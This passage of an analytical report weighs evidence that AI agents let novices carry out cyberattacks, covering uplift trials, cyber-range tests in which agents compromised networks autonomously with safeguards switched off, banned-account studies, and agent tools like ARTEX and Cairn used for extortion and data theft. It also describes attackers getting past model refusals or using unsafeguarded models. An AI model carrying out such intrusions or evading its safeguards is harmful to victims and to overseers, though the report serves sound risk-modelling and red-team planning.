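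One beginner-level challenge took the student seven hours, compared with a survey group average of less than two, partly because the framework couldn't operate a standard tool and the student had to do some of the work by hand. But the hardest of the five took the student four hours, while the survey group averaged almost eight. The student made 20 attempts over ten hours at the one challenge they didn't solve. They tended to try more approaches than other people but spent less time on each.

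The student's account closely matches RAND's idea of onboarding. Before the study, the student's main obstacle was not knowing "how and where to start". The framework suggested an order of work and broke the problem into small steps. By the end, the student could do beginner-level tasks without it.

The study had one participant, a student who was also one of its two authors. The student had about six years of experience operating and maintaining computer systems, which fits what Irregular's matrix calls a technical non-expert. Schachner and Wachter accept that this experience may explain much of the student's success. The survey group reported its times from memory, and some challenges had been tried by as few as four of its members. The study is more useful for showing where a beginner gets stuck than for estimating uplift.

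A larger comparison comes from a three-day competition run by Hack The Box, a security training company. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* reports that 120 teams used AI agents under human supervision and 958 teams were human-only. About 73% of the teams with AI solved at least one challenge, compared with 46% of the human-only teams. Across all participants, the solve rate was 3.2 times as high with AI, but among the top 5% of teams it was only 1.69 times as high. Hack The Box reports that the best human team solved all 36 challenges, while the best AI team solved 32.

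Reports of the competition disagree about how AI affected novices. Help Net Security reports that AI gave the greatest advantage to lower-ranked teams, whereas IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) reports weaker outcomes for less-skilled teams. Hack The Box itself warns that beginners may lack the knowledge to check an AI system's output or direct its work. A team's final rank doesn't reliably show how skilled its members were beforehand, because using AI may have changed the rank. Teams also chose whether to use agents, and those able to set one up may well have been more skilled or motivated to begin with. The competition therefore can't show whether agents help novices more than experts.

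### How delegation works

A person who gets advice from a chatbot does all the work between messages. In the RAND trial, a novice had to describe the problem, understand the reply, act on it, notice what happened and decide what to ask next. A mistake at any step could end the attempt.

An AI agent does most of this itself. It consists of a model and software that runs the model's commands on a computer and returns the results. The person states a goal, and the agent makes a plan, takes an action, reads the result and tries something else if the action failed. It continues until it reaches the goal, runs out of money or gives up.

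This loop works well on computers because an agent whose command fails usually gets an error message within seconds. A novice growing cells may wait days to find out that something is wrong. But some mistakes on computers produce no message. For example, an agent may get no sign that its action alerted a security analyst, so it can't learn from that mistake.

Delegating the work to an AI agent changes which parts of an attacker profile matter. The attacker's own knowledge matters much less, and so does their ability to ask good questions and notice wrong answers. They also need less patience, since the agent can work overnight. They still need a motive, money for computing, access to a capable model that won't refuse the task, and sometimes a login or a contact at the target. Their fear of being caught also still matters.

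In the risk formula, the success rate *s* now depends mainly on the agent and the target, and is roughly the same for everyone who can use the agent. In the earlier invented example, novices made 100 attempts a year and experts made one. Advice that made the novices ten times as likely to succeed gave them only 0.1 successes a year. If they instead delegated each attempt to an agent with a 0.3 chance of success, they would succeed 30 times a year, compared with 0.3 times for experts with the same chance.

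Limits on access can bring that number down again. Suppose only one novice attempt in ten involves an agent, and safeguards stop nine in ten of those. Novices would then have about 0.3 successes a year, the same as the experts. A modeller who expects novices to delegate the work to agents should therefore spend more effort estimating how many ill-intentioned people can get an unrestricted agent, and less on measuring how much those people know.

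The person still needs some skill. They may have to install the software, choose a victim worth attacking and recognise which stolen files are valuable. The extortionist would also have to get the clinic to pay. An agent might help with all of this, but tests of hacking ability don't measure that help.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, as quoted by TechInformed, found that AI systems "cannot reliably execute long, multi-stage attack sequences" without human help. Researchers had seen agents run irrelevant commands, lose track of what they had already done and fail to recover from simple errors. Several tests from later in 2026 have made that finding out of date, and Anthropic has seen real attackers use AI to direct attacks without human intervention.

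### The same challenges without the novices

After the trial, RAND gave its challenges to Claude Code, an Anthropic agent that people mostly use for programming. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reports that the agent solved every one in under an hour, including those that almost nobody in the trial had completed in eight hours with a chatbot. It used Claude Sonnet and Opus 4.6, which were publicly available at the time and cost less than $20 in total to use.

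The researchers wrote simple prompts that contained no meaningful knowledge of hacking, and stepped in only when a process froze. They conclude that anyone who can install Claude Code could now solve the challenges. They also think it reasonable to assume that novices can exploit many systems that lack recent security updates, or will be able to very soon. Novices used to depend on attack programs that skilled programmers had already written, such as the toolkits Lipson described, but Claude Code can write and run such programs on request.

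Sperisen and colleagues' results are strong evidence about the agent but weaker evidence about novices, because researchers did the prompting. An expert who writes a simple prompt still knows what a successful attack looks like, what to leave out and whether a frozen process matters. A novice might not manage the installation, although a chatbot could help. The researchers also saw one model use progress that another model had made on the same target, which saved time and money. Some of the measured costs may therefore be lower than what an attacker starting from nothing would pay.

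The targets were also easier to attack than a defended company, because they contained weaknesses for participants to find and nobody was watching for intruders. Sperisen and colleagues recommend that future tests include defenders who can detect and respond to attacks. They also point out that tests of attack alone don't measure any help AI gives defenders.

### The AI Security Institute's network tests

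The AI Security Institute tests agents on "cyber ranges", which are simulated networks where an agent must complete a long attack by itself. Its paper *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* covers seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. Each model attempted a 32-step attack on a company network and a 7-step attack on an industrial control system. Performance improved log-linearly with computation, meaning that each tenfold increase in computation produced about the same improvement. The researchers saw no point at which more computation stopped helping.

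Attackers who delegate the work to an AI agent can therefore still get further by spending more. If raising the budget from $100 to $1,000 produces a certain gain, the same gain again would take a budget of $10,000. But a better model can achieve the same result for less, so the advantage of having more money may not last long.

An earlier range, The Last Ones, simulates a small company with weak defences. The institute reported in April 2026 that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to get through it. The institute then built harder ranges. The hardest, Zero Energy, imitates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research. It took five months to build, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre helped review its design. Unlike the earlier ranges, it has no deliberate route for an attacker to find.

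On 1 December the AI Security Institute announced in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that two OpenAI models had compromised this network without human help in every completed run. The figures in the table come from Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
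|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. It succeeded in all twelve runs, and a model with a 75% success rate would have only about a 3% chance of doing that, so it was reliable on this network. Every run had the same target, so the results don't show how it would do on other networks.

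*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the agents received only an objective. They formed hypotheses about how the defences worked, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. The institute had not seen this behaviour in its ranges before. One would expect it of a skilled human attacker, but a novice with a toolkit could never do this part of the work. The result supports OpenAI's decision to rate the models at its highest level of cyber capability, which covers new attacks that a model devises and carries out from only a high-level goal.

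Several conditions made the test easier than a real attack:

- The researchers had switched off the models' cyber safeguards.
- The network had automated protection, but no people or AI systems were watching for intruders or responding to them.
- A configuration mistake gave the agents more access to internal systems at the start than the institute had intended, although they had no login.
- One of the standard Windows protections was off, and the systems lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards.

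Other conditions may have made it harder. The agents had no internet access, and the network had no real users to trick into giving up a password. The network was also small, with no cloud services or old, forgotten systems, so there were fewer ways in. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), the institute regards the result as "a floor, not a ceiling" for what the models can do. Its next version of the range will have starting points outside and inside the network, to separate breaking in from moving around afterwards.

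How much these conditions matter depends on the target. A bank employs people to watch its network day and night, so a test without defenders is weak evidence of whether an agent could rob it. A small clinic, like the test network, probably has nobody watching, and it may also have old software, late updates and staff who open unexpected attachments. The extra starting access makes the test a poor guide to an attack by a stranger, but a former receptionist whose login still works would have more access to the clinic than the agents had to Zero Energy.

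Safeguards are harder to account for. The AI Security Institute warns in *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) that its results do not reflect the models' performance in public use. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a test of attempts to bypass its cyber safeguards, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Attackers can rephrase refused requests, so they may get further than the 91.5% refusal rate suggests, but each attempt gives OpenAI another chance to notice them.

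A safeguard on one company's model protects little if an attacker can use another. Claude Sonnet and Opus 4.6 were enough for RAND's challenges in spring 2026. If open-weight models trail the best closed ones by six months to a year, as estimated in Zhang's taxonomy, an open-weight model that could solve those challenges without any supervision would appear between late 2026 and spring 2027, and one that could defeat Zero Energy would appear in the second half of 2027. These dates are rough because the estimate may not hold for hacking.

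Irregular also tested GPT-6 Astra on other targets, with less uniform results. In one set of tests, agents look for unknown flaws in real software and hardware. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra's success rates were 63% on easy challenges, 30% on medium ones and 39% on hard ones. Neither Astra nor GPT-5.6 Sol solved any challenges at the highest level, "elite". In another set of tests, which used attack scenarios, Astra's average success rate was 59%, compared with 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

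Irregular's results suggest that an agent still can't break into everything. Astra also did better on hard challenges than on medium ones, so a difficulty rating may be a poor predictor of an agent's success. A modeller could easily be wrong to assume that a target too hard for a novice is also too hard for the novice's agent.

### What cheap attacks do to the choice of victims

Irregular's essay *Offense at Scale* explains why the cost of an attack matters as much as whether an agent can complete one. Many defences depend on what it calls "attacker scarcity", the assumption that serious attacks require rare experts who have time for only a few targets. A software company with 50 employees and poor defences could therefore feel fairly safe. Irregular argues that this protection weakens when AI makes the specialist steps cheap.

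An attack for profit is worthwhile only if the chance of success multiplied by the payment exceeds the cost. Irregular doesn't put prices on its argument, but a rough calculation illustrates it. If an expert's time costs $20,000 per attempt and one attempt in four leads to a payment, the attacker needs more than $80,000 from each victim who pays, which rules out most clinics. If an agent does the work for $168, the median cost on Zero Energy, and succeeds as often, the attacker needs just over $672.

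The real cost of an attempt would be higher than $168, because that figure excludes the work of finding a victim, negotiating and laundering the money, as well as the risk of prison. Adding $2,000 for these would raise the payment needed to break even to about $8,700, which many small organisations could still afford. The success rate could also be far lower than one in four, and defenders can lower it. At $168 an attempt, a defence that cut the success rate to one in a hundred would raise the break-even payment from $672 to $16,800, so basic protection could still persuade an attacker to go elsewhere.

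Irregular also criticises tests that count only complete attacks. A model that reliably speeds up the hardest step can make an operation much cheaper, even if a person has to direct the rest. This is a fair criticism of the RAND trial's main outcome, which would miss a large gain at one step if participants then failed at the next. But it applies more to skilled attackers, such as criminal groups, because they can complete the other steps themselves. A novice gains very little from excellent help with one step if they don't know what to do next.

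Defenders can use AI too, but Irregular expects attackers to gain more, because they can concentrate on the weakest point while defenders have to protect everything. It also expects more alarms, both real and false, than human analysts can handle. Irregular sells security testing, so it has an interest in this conclusion, and so far its argument rests on test results and reasoning about incentives. The phishing figures that Lukošiūtė and Swanda cite are a reason for caution, because complaints did not rise notably when the cost of writing emails fell sharply. If breaking into networks became similarly cheaper, successful extortion would rise only if attackers had been limited by the difficulty of breaking in rather than of getting paid.

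### Why the results differ

The studies disagree less than they seem to, because they tested different things.

| Test | AI | What the person did | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND trial | Leading chatbots of August 2025 and earlier | All of the hands-on work | Little clear uplift; harder chains almost never completed |
| Austrian beginner study | An agent, mostly with Claude 3.5 Haiku and 3.7 Sonnet | Worked alongside the agent | Four of five challenges solved |
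| RAND's second test | Claude Code with Sonnet and Opus 4.6 | Gave simple prompts and restarted frozen processes | All challenges solved |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra | Set the objective | Network compromised in every completed run |

RAND's two studies used the same challenges, so the tasks can't explain the difference between their results. But the later study used newer models, had the AI do the work instead of giving advice, and used researchers in place of the participants.

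Better models account for at least part of the improvement. GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July 2026, failed on Zero Energy in the role where the Astra models succeeded, although the institute notes it might have succeeded with more time or different prompts. The Austrian student had an agent, but its older models got stuck. An agent built on a weak model may therefore do little more for a novice than a chatbot would.

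Removing the person from most of the work probably also helped. In the computer-based biology study, models often scored higher alone than when novices used them, and novices who deferred to the models tended to do better. Participants in the RAND trial could similarly have held the models back by misunderstanding good advice or giving up too early. RAND could test this by running the 2025 models as agents on its challenges. If the models solved most of the challenges, the novices were holding them back, and if they failed, the models were the main limit.

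The newer tests deserve more weight than the trial in estimates of current risk. The trial is still useful for modelling attackers who only have access to a chatbot, and for its evidence about where novices give up. But it is not proof that AI does little for novice hackers today, because it tested models from 2025 as advisers, and attackers no longer have to limit AI to giving advice.

### A trial of novices directing agents

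Neither agent test measured what happens when a novice is in charge. RAND's researchers did the prompting themselves, and the AI Security Institute did not measure how much the models it tested could help a human attacker. Zorz reports that the institute thinks a person could improve the agent's results by steering it. If only experts can steer well, skill would still affect how good an attack is, but it would not determine who can attack at all.

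A trial could give novices, programmers and security professionals the same agent and simulated network, and also run the agent on its own. If all three groups did about as well as the agent alone, that would be strong evidence that threat models for such targets no longer need to account for the attacker's skill. If novices did worse, their session records would show whether they had failed to install the software, described the goal badly, interrupted an agent that was doing well or accepted a false report of success.

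Such a trial could be small if the effect is as big as the agent tests suggest. If 80% of novices succeeded with an agent and 5% without one, ten people in each group would be enough to detect the difference more than nine times in ten. Active Site, by contrast, had 153 participants and still could not rule out a substantial effect. Comparing novices with experts would take more people, since the gap between them might be small.

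The researchers would also need to decide whether to leave the safeguards on. A trial with the safeguards off would show what a novice could do with a stolen or open-weight model of the same ability, while a trial with them on would show how often an ordinary customer gets past a refusal and whether novices are worse at this than experts. A novice also may not realise that the agent has attracted attention or know when to stop. The agent tests left this out, but the trial could test it by adding a security team to the simulated network.

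## What records of real attacks show

Tests have not settled how well a novice can direct an AI agent against a real victim, but some attackers with little skill have already tried. The evidence covers only attacks that somebody noticed, and it comes from AI companies that ban accounts, security firms that find attackers' servers, and governments that collect breach reports.

### Anthropic's 832 banned accounts

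Guru and colleagues studied 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100 with three parts:

- Threat (up to 35 points) covers how clearly the person meant harm, how technically sophisticated they seemed, how they tried to avoid detection, and what other intelligence suggested about them.
- Vulnerability (up to 35 points) covers how much the model could contribute to the harm, and how easily the person's way of using it allowed automation.
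- Impact (up to 30 points) covers the actual or possible consequences.

The share of accounts that scored medium risk or higher rose from 33.5% in the first half of the period to 56.1% in the second. Most people used Claude to prepare for attacks, and 560 of the 832 used it to develop malicious software. Over the year, requests shifted slightly towards work inside a victim's network. The 54 accounts that used Claude to move between computers in a network had an average risk score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all accounts.

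The correlation between technical sophistication and the rest of the score was only 0.28, so differences in sophistication explain about 8% of the variation in the rest (0.28² ≈ 0.08). The number of techniques a person used was an equally weak predictor. Guru and colleagues argue that the most dangerous attackers now stand out for their orchestration, meaning how well they set up an AI agent to link the stages of an attack and make decisions along the way.

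The main example is GTG-1002, Anthropic's name for the attacker behind an espionage campaign the company disclosed in November 2025. GTG-1002 used 30 techniques, fewer than several low-risk accounts, yet received the maximum risk score of 100. The attacker connected Claude Code to standard security-testing tools so that Claude could explore networks, decide what to try next and gather data by itself. People set the strategy and directed the final theft. The campaign compromised government and critical infrastructure targets in several countries.

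These findings are weaker evidence about novices than they appear. Guru and colleagues accept that better detection may have contributed to the rise in risk scores. For better detection to explain the whole rise, Anthropic's chance of catching a riskier account would have had to grow about 2.5 times as much as its chance of catching a low-risk one. That would be a large change, but a smaller one could still explain part of the rise. The researchers also included only accounts with enough detail to analyse, which may have favoured different people in each half of the year.

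The low correlation is also unreliable because Claude graded each person's sophistication from their prompts and use of tools. This method may underrate an expert who writes careless prompts in a hurry and overrate a novice who has a good tool. Random grading errors make any correlation look weaker. For example, if 60% of the variation in the grades reflected real skill and 80% of the variation in the rest of the score reflected real risk, a true correlation of 0.40 would appear as about 0.28. The accounts were chosen for their detailed records, which could weaken the correlation further if some records were detailed because the person was skilled and others because the person did something alarming.

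Even an accurate score would not measure uplift, because nobody knows what these people would have done without Claude. The claim about orchestration also depends heavily on GTG-1002, which was not the work of novices. Someone had to build the system that let Claude run the attack, and in 2025 that probably took considerable skill. Guru and colleagues warned in June 2026 that traditional ways of ranking attackers would fail once low-skilled people could build and operate such systems. A free system of this kind appeared the next month.

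### Attackers whom investigators judged unskilled

Individual cases show in more detail what the AI did and what the person contributed. One of the clearest involves Cairn, a free program that uses AI models to pursue whatever goal its user types in. Some criminals left their copies of Cairn open on the internet, where researchers at NorForge, a consultancy that specialises in isolating AI agents, could read the instructions and the results. Sanabria (2026) reports in *The Script Kiddy Bar Has Been Lowered* that the instructions included "fetch credit cards" and "fetch crypto", and that Cairn found both.

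About 90% of the attempts failed. The attackers spent $4.17 per target, or about $50 for each one they broke into. Sanabria considers this inefficient, and the success rate is far below the perfect record of the best agents on the AI Security Institute's test network. But the attacks are cheap for a criminal, who would spend about $1,000 on AI for each payment even if only one break-in in twenty led to a payment. Cairn mostly found basic mistakes, such as services that didn't require a password.

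Sanabria puts the attackers' technical ability close to zero, which may be slightly too low. The attackers got Cairn running and added tools from hacking competitions to it, which suggests that at least one of them had some experience. They may have been closer to the technical non-expert in Irregular's matrix than to someone with no technical background.

Two other cases come from an August 2025 report by Anthropic. CircleID's *Advanced AI is reshaping the cybercriminal landscape at alarming speed* describes North Korean workers who used Claude to pass as qualified software engineers and get remote jobs at Western technology companies. They were "often unskilled" and relied almost entirely on AI to write code and prepare for interviews. Their jobs gave them access without a break-in, so a modeller should treat them as insiders.

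In the other case, one attacker used an AI coding agent to extort at least 17 organisations in a month, including hospitals and government agencies, according to Help Net Security's *AI is becoming a core tool in cybercrime, Anthropic warns*. Some demands exceeded $500,000. PC Gamer's *The vibes are bad because vibe hacking is real* reports that Anthropic believes such an operation used to require a team. This is good evidence that AI replaced labour, but it is less clear how much skill AI replaced.

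| Attacker | What the AI supplied | What the person already had |
|---|---|---|
| Cairn users | Finding weaknesses; choosing and carrying out the technical steps | Motive, money for a model, a working server, some borrowed tools |
| North Korean remote workers | Code, interview preparation, professional writing | The backing of a state and time to apply for jobs |
| Lone extortionist | Scanning networks, stealing logins, writing ransom notes | Motive, practice with a coding agent, possibly hacking skill |

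In all three cases, companies inferred the attackers' skill from what they typed or how they behaved. These inferences can be wrong, because people often ask AI to do things they could do themselves. Security Management's *Cyber Crime at Scale* adds that all ten case studies in Anthropic's report involve Claude, so the report leaves out people who used other models.

Some novices would not appear in an AI company's records. CircleID also describes a criminal in the UK who used Claude to develop ransomware (software that locks a victim's files until they pay) and sold it for as little as $400. Anthropic could ban the seller, but the buyers may never have used Claude.

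### ARTEX

ARTEX, a free program that its developer said was for authorised security testing, appeared in July 2026. According to the FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026), attackers have used it since at least August. Like Cairn, it runs AI agents that pursue whatever goal the user types in. ARTEX has no model of its own, so the user connects it to one from an AI company or to an open-weight model. Some attackers gained privileged access less than three hours after choosing a target.

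The FBI warns that ARTEX allows people with "minimal technical expertise" to attack many targets at once. Adam Meyers of the security company CrowdStrike told ABC News for *What is ARTEX* (2026) that would-be hackers used to have the intent but not the skill, and that "now you only need the intent to be successful". If he is right, the filter that Amodei described no longer works for this kind of crime.

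Judging by Cairn's failure rate, Meyers overstates the case, and his company sells protection against such attacks. His remark and the FBI's warning describe what ARTEX makes possible but don't establish how many of its users are novices. *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at 'machine speed'* (Greig, 2026) reports that Microsoft found Chinese state-backed attackers using it, so some users clearly are not novices. Amazon found groups that used it to steal credentials for AI models, then used the stolen access to search for more. In South Korea, attackers with ARTEX took the personal information of about 67,000 people from financial institutions, but the FBI does not identify the attackers or their level of skill.

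Even the size of an attack can be uncertain. State-backed attackers used ARTEX against ConnectWise, a company whose software other firms use to manage their computers. The FBI's alert of 13 November states that the attack "enabled access" to more than 2,250 customers' systems. The version published six days later in Salina Post's *FBI warning* (2026) mentions only "attempted sign-ins". A modeller might therefore count 2,250 successes or none, depending on which version they used.

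ARTEX continued to spread after its developer removed it from the code-sharing site GitHub on 8 October. Other people had copied and modified it, and a commercial version was on sale. By early November, researchers had found more than 1,600 ARTEX control panels exposed on the internet. ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026), citing The Hacker News, reports a later count of 8,427 panels between June and late November, about 90% of which first appeared after the removal. This count includes panels run by security researchers as well as attackers, and because it covers several months, it may include panels that had gone offline by the end.

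The FBI reports that attackers most often connected ARTEX to cheap Chinese models, especially DeepSeek's Flash family. These models had no visible safeguards when users presented the task as a security test. An attacker using ARTEX may therefore need neither an account with a closely supervised AI company nor the skill to get around a refusal.

### Warnings and counts from autumn 2026

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published the blog post *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* on 24 November. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the NCSC had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The agency named ARTEX, Cairn and four similar tools, which were faster, cheaper and more exhaustive than people working without them, and learned from failures at once. But the agency had seen no new weaknesses and judged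 that good security practice would prevent nearly all of the attacks.

The NCSC also wrote that the tools "provide no new capability the typical threat actor would have access to". A typical attacker already has some skill, and methods familiar to them can still be new to a novice who could not use them before. The NCSC's judgement is therefore compatible with a large change in who can attack, though it does not prove one.

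It is unclear when the rise began. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) said on 22 September that nobody had yet observed a rise in attacks to match the record number of software fixes. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months* (Martin, 2026) reported on 3 November that experts had still not seen a corresponding rise in exploitation. Three weeks later, the NCSC dated the increase in AI-assisted attacks to September. Investigators may have recognised earlier attacks only after they learned what ARTEX's traffic looked like. Attackers may also have switched to AI tools at first without making many more attacks in total.

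Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026) gives the number of breaches through unauthorised access that businesses reported to Japan's privacy regulator. The daily rates in the table are calculated from those figures.

| Period | Reports | Reports a day |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 to March 2026 | 1,256 | 3.4 |
| April to August 2026 | 961 | 6.3 |
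| September 2026 | 303 | 10.1 |
| 1 to 16 October 2026 | 830 | 51.9 |

The daily attack rate in early October was five times September's. Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026) attributes many of the attacks to AI tools, while Xinhua does not mention AI. The rate from April to August was nearly double the previous year's. Attackers had ARTEX for only a small part of that period, so something else must have caused most of the earlier increase.

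Breaches at outside suppliers may also have contributed. *Data breaches via outsourced services surge in Japan* (Tuoi Tre News, 2026) cites a survey that found a surge in breaches through services such as email distribution platforms. If an attacker breaks into one supplier with 100 business customers and each files a report, that one attack could add 100 to the count. On the other hand, the regulator's figures leave out financial and telecommunications firms, and Greig reports that attackers used ARTEX against Japanese financial institutions. The October jump is large enough to matter, but it doesn't measure how many attacks came from people using AI, or how many of those people were novices.

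On 5 December the FBI widened its warning from ARTEX to AI attack tools in general. The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) describes campaigns since at least October against critical infrastructure worldwide, including government and law enforcement. (The Trump administration has told agencies to call AI "super intelligence".) Skinner (2026) notes in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* that the FBI did not identify the targeted agencies or the culprits, and announced no arrests. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency reported that it had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools.

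The FBI published its first ARTEX alert during a series of failures at Microsoft, American banks and the aviation authority, when it was easy to blame AI for unrelated problems. *What is ARTEX?* (Stanton, 2026) found that officials had not linked any of these failures to ARTEX, and that several had technical causes.

### The criminologists' objection

*Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026) makes the strongest case that AI has changed ordinary cybercrime less than people claim. The researchers, from the Cambridge Cybercrime Centre and two Scottish universities, criticise reports from security companies, which have an incentive to present small experiments as a major trend. They looked instead at what people in the criminal underground told one another.

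Researchers searched a collection of more than 100 million posts for AI-related terms and selected 97,895 matching discussions that began between November 2022 and December 2025. They analysed about 3,200 of these closely, and one researcher read more than 20,000 others. They found little sign that AI had helped beginners, who still got more use from ready-made attack programs than from AI. People with some programming ability used chatbots to save time on routine code, much as they had used search engines. More experienced users often mocked forum members who tried to write malicious software with AI, and several people warned that users had to understand code to notice the AI's mistakes.

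Sellers advertised "dark AI" products as chatbots without safeguards. These products attracted plenty of interest, but Hughes and colleagues found no significant evidence that they had helped beginners learn or build working tools. The apparent developers of one product admitted that it was "nothing more than an unrestricted ChatGPT". Safeguards on mainstream models also seemed to work. By late 2024, ways around them had become harder to find and usually lasted only a few days or a week.

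Hughes and colleagues attribute these findings partly to how the cybercrime business works. Much of it was automated before AI, and newcomers could already buy attack tools or pay someone to run them. The harder part is often administrative work, such as managing customers and turning stolen goods into cash. People also get into cybercrime through friendships and a shared culture, which a chatbot doesn't provide. AI had its clearest effects on some romance scams and on activities that were already highly automated, such as manipulating search results and running fake social media accounts.

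Forum posts have limits as evidence, some of which the researchers point out. Successful criminals may keep their methods to themselves, though Hughes and colleagues reply that a seller with a working AI method would have good reason to boast about it. People are also poor judges of their own productivity. The forums underrepresent organised gangs and states, and a novice who gets everything from an AI agent might have no reason to join a forum.

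A more serious limitation is that the discussions end on 10 December 2025, seven months before ARTEX appeared. The study is good evidence that chatbots and coding assistants had done little for unskilled criminals by that December, which fits the weak results of the RAND trial, but it is not evidence against the reports from autumn 2026. The Cairn users broke in with instructions that showed no understanding of code, so the claim that AI is of little use to beginners now looks out of date, at least for attacks on badly protected systems.

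Other parts of the argument have held up better. Hughes and colleagues expected beginners to prefer ready-made tools, and ARTEX is one, though it is more adaptable than the older toolkits. The autumn figures count attacks and breaches, not criminal income, so they don't show whether getting paid is still the bottleneck.

The same researchers could test this by repeating their study with discussions from autumn 2026. If AI has removed the need for skill, they should find beginners describing successful break-ins and fewer requests to experts for help. They might also find complaints about stolen data that nobody will buy if AI has not made crime more profitable.

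### What the records leave out

Most records omit failed attempts, so they cannot provide the success rate *s* in a risk estimate. If investigators find 50 break-ins by novices, there may have been 500 attempts with a 10% success rate or 5,000 with a 1% success rate. These call for different responses, since better defences mainly reduce the success rate and deterrence mainly reduces the number of attempts. The Cairn case is a rare exception because the attackers left their failures visible. But people who forget to protect their own servers may also be worse at attacking, so other users may fail less often than the 90% seen in that case.

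Undetected attacks distort comparisons between novices and experts. The NCSC describes the new tools as noisy and easy to detect, while a skilled spy tries to leave no trace. Suppose novices and experts each break into 100 organisations, and investigators discover 60 of the novices' break-ins but only 20 of the experts'. Novices would then account for three quarters of the known cases but only half of the break-ins. Changes in detection also distort trends. Defenders learn what to look for from publicity about ARTEX, so the number of known AI-assisted attacks could rise even if the actual number did not.

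The hardest gap to fill in these records is what attackers would have done without AI. A person who used ARTEX to break into a company through an unprotected login page might otherwise have used an older tool, hired someone else, or given up. If 40 of 100 people who broke in this way would have succeeded without AI, then AI added 60 break-ins, but if 90 would have, it added only 10.

A sudden change in access to AI could allow a rough comparison of real attackers with and without it. The removal of ARTEX from GitHub might have allowed this if copies had not already been in circulation. If a widely used model became unavailable for a few weeks, investigators could check whether attacks fell among the groups that had depended on it. They would still have to work out how many of those attackers had switched to another model.

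## How to plan a red-team exercise around attacker profiles

An AI company has to decide whether to release a model before it has records of attacks, but it can run a red-team exercise, a test in which people or programs play the attacker to find out what harm a system allows. The result depends heavily on which attacker they play. Zhang argues that a company should write down the attacker profile before it designs the test, much as medical researchers register a trial before they collect data. Otherwise the company could choose a convenient attacker after seeing the results.

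### The choices that follow from a profile

Participants who play the attacker should match the profile in subject knowledge and experience with AI. A company needs office workers with no technical training to imitate the extortionist, and science graduates with little laboratory experience to imitate the lone actor. *STREAM (ChemBio)* reports that practical limits may lead organisations to use their own employees instead, and that an AI company's staff may be more technically sophisticated than many attackers. Colleagues might also help one another even when the test is meant to measure what one person can do. Such help would be realistic if the profile described a gang. For groups, Zhang suggests several sessions in which participants divide the work.

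Some attackers already know part of what an attack requires. A participant without that knowledge could fail at a step where the attacker would need no help, and the test would understate the danger. Zhang suggests giving participants prepared hints that cover what the attacker would already know. For the radicalised graduate researcher, Zhang would recruit people with doctorates and set them planning tasks, because that attacker needs a collaborator more than basic knowledge.

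The attacker profile also determines which models and tools testers use. Zhang proposes that testers match their elicitation effort, meaning how hard they try to get a model's best performance, to the attacker's skill with AI. They might use only ordinary prompts to simulate someone with basic skill, but also retrain the model and connect it to other software to simulate an expert. Most attackers can also compare answers from several companies' models, so a test with one model may miss some of the help they get.

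A red team can test a model with its safeguards on or off. According to the Frontier Model Forum, developers often test a model before adding safeguards, again afterwards, and once more as close to release as possible. The extortionist's profile needs both kinds of test, because this person might use a consumer subscription or a tool that someone else has built on an open-weight model.

Time and money affect the result more than a test report may suggest. Developers often let a model try a task several times and count it as solved if any try succeeds. If each try has an independent 2% chance of success, the chance of solving the task is about 10% with five tries and 87% with a hundred. Zhang asks which of these rates fits the attacker's budget. The AI Security Institute found no point at which more computation stopped helping its agents, so a test with a $20 budget can't represent an attacker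 with $1,000. Participants also need time to get used to an unfamiliar laboratory or program before the test resembles an attack.

The tools the comparison group may use depend on the decision the test will inform. If the group has only the internet, the test measures everything AI adds. If it also has the AI tools already on sale, the test measures what one more release would add, which is closer to the question a company faces. But ten releases in a row could each add little enough to pass, and those additions could add up, so the company should occasionally repeat the comparison with the internet alone.

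A test that counts only complete attacks gives little information when almost everyone fails. In the Active Site trial, Hong and colleagues set an intermediate milestone for each laboratory task to address this. The AI group reached the milestones more often in every task except producing the virus. But the milestones came fairly late in each task, so they could not distinguish people who had made a good start from those who had hardly begun. The researchers therefore also tracked 22 smaller steps. For cyber tests, Aguirre and colleagues recommend concentrating on bottleneck tasks, where a little help could quickly lead to more successful attacks.

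Repeated measurements can also show whether a test was too short. In the computer-based biology study, Zhang and colleagues recorded each participant's best guess at regular intervals. On most tests, people with AI improved over time while people without it hardly did, so stopping early would have made the uplift look smaller.

### What expert testers miss

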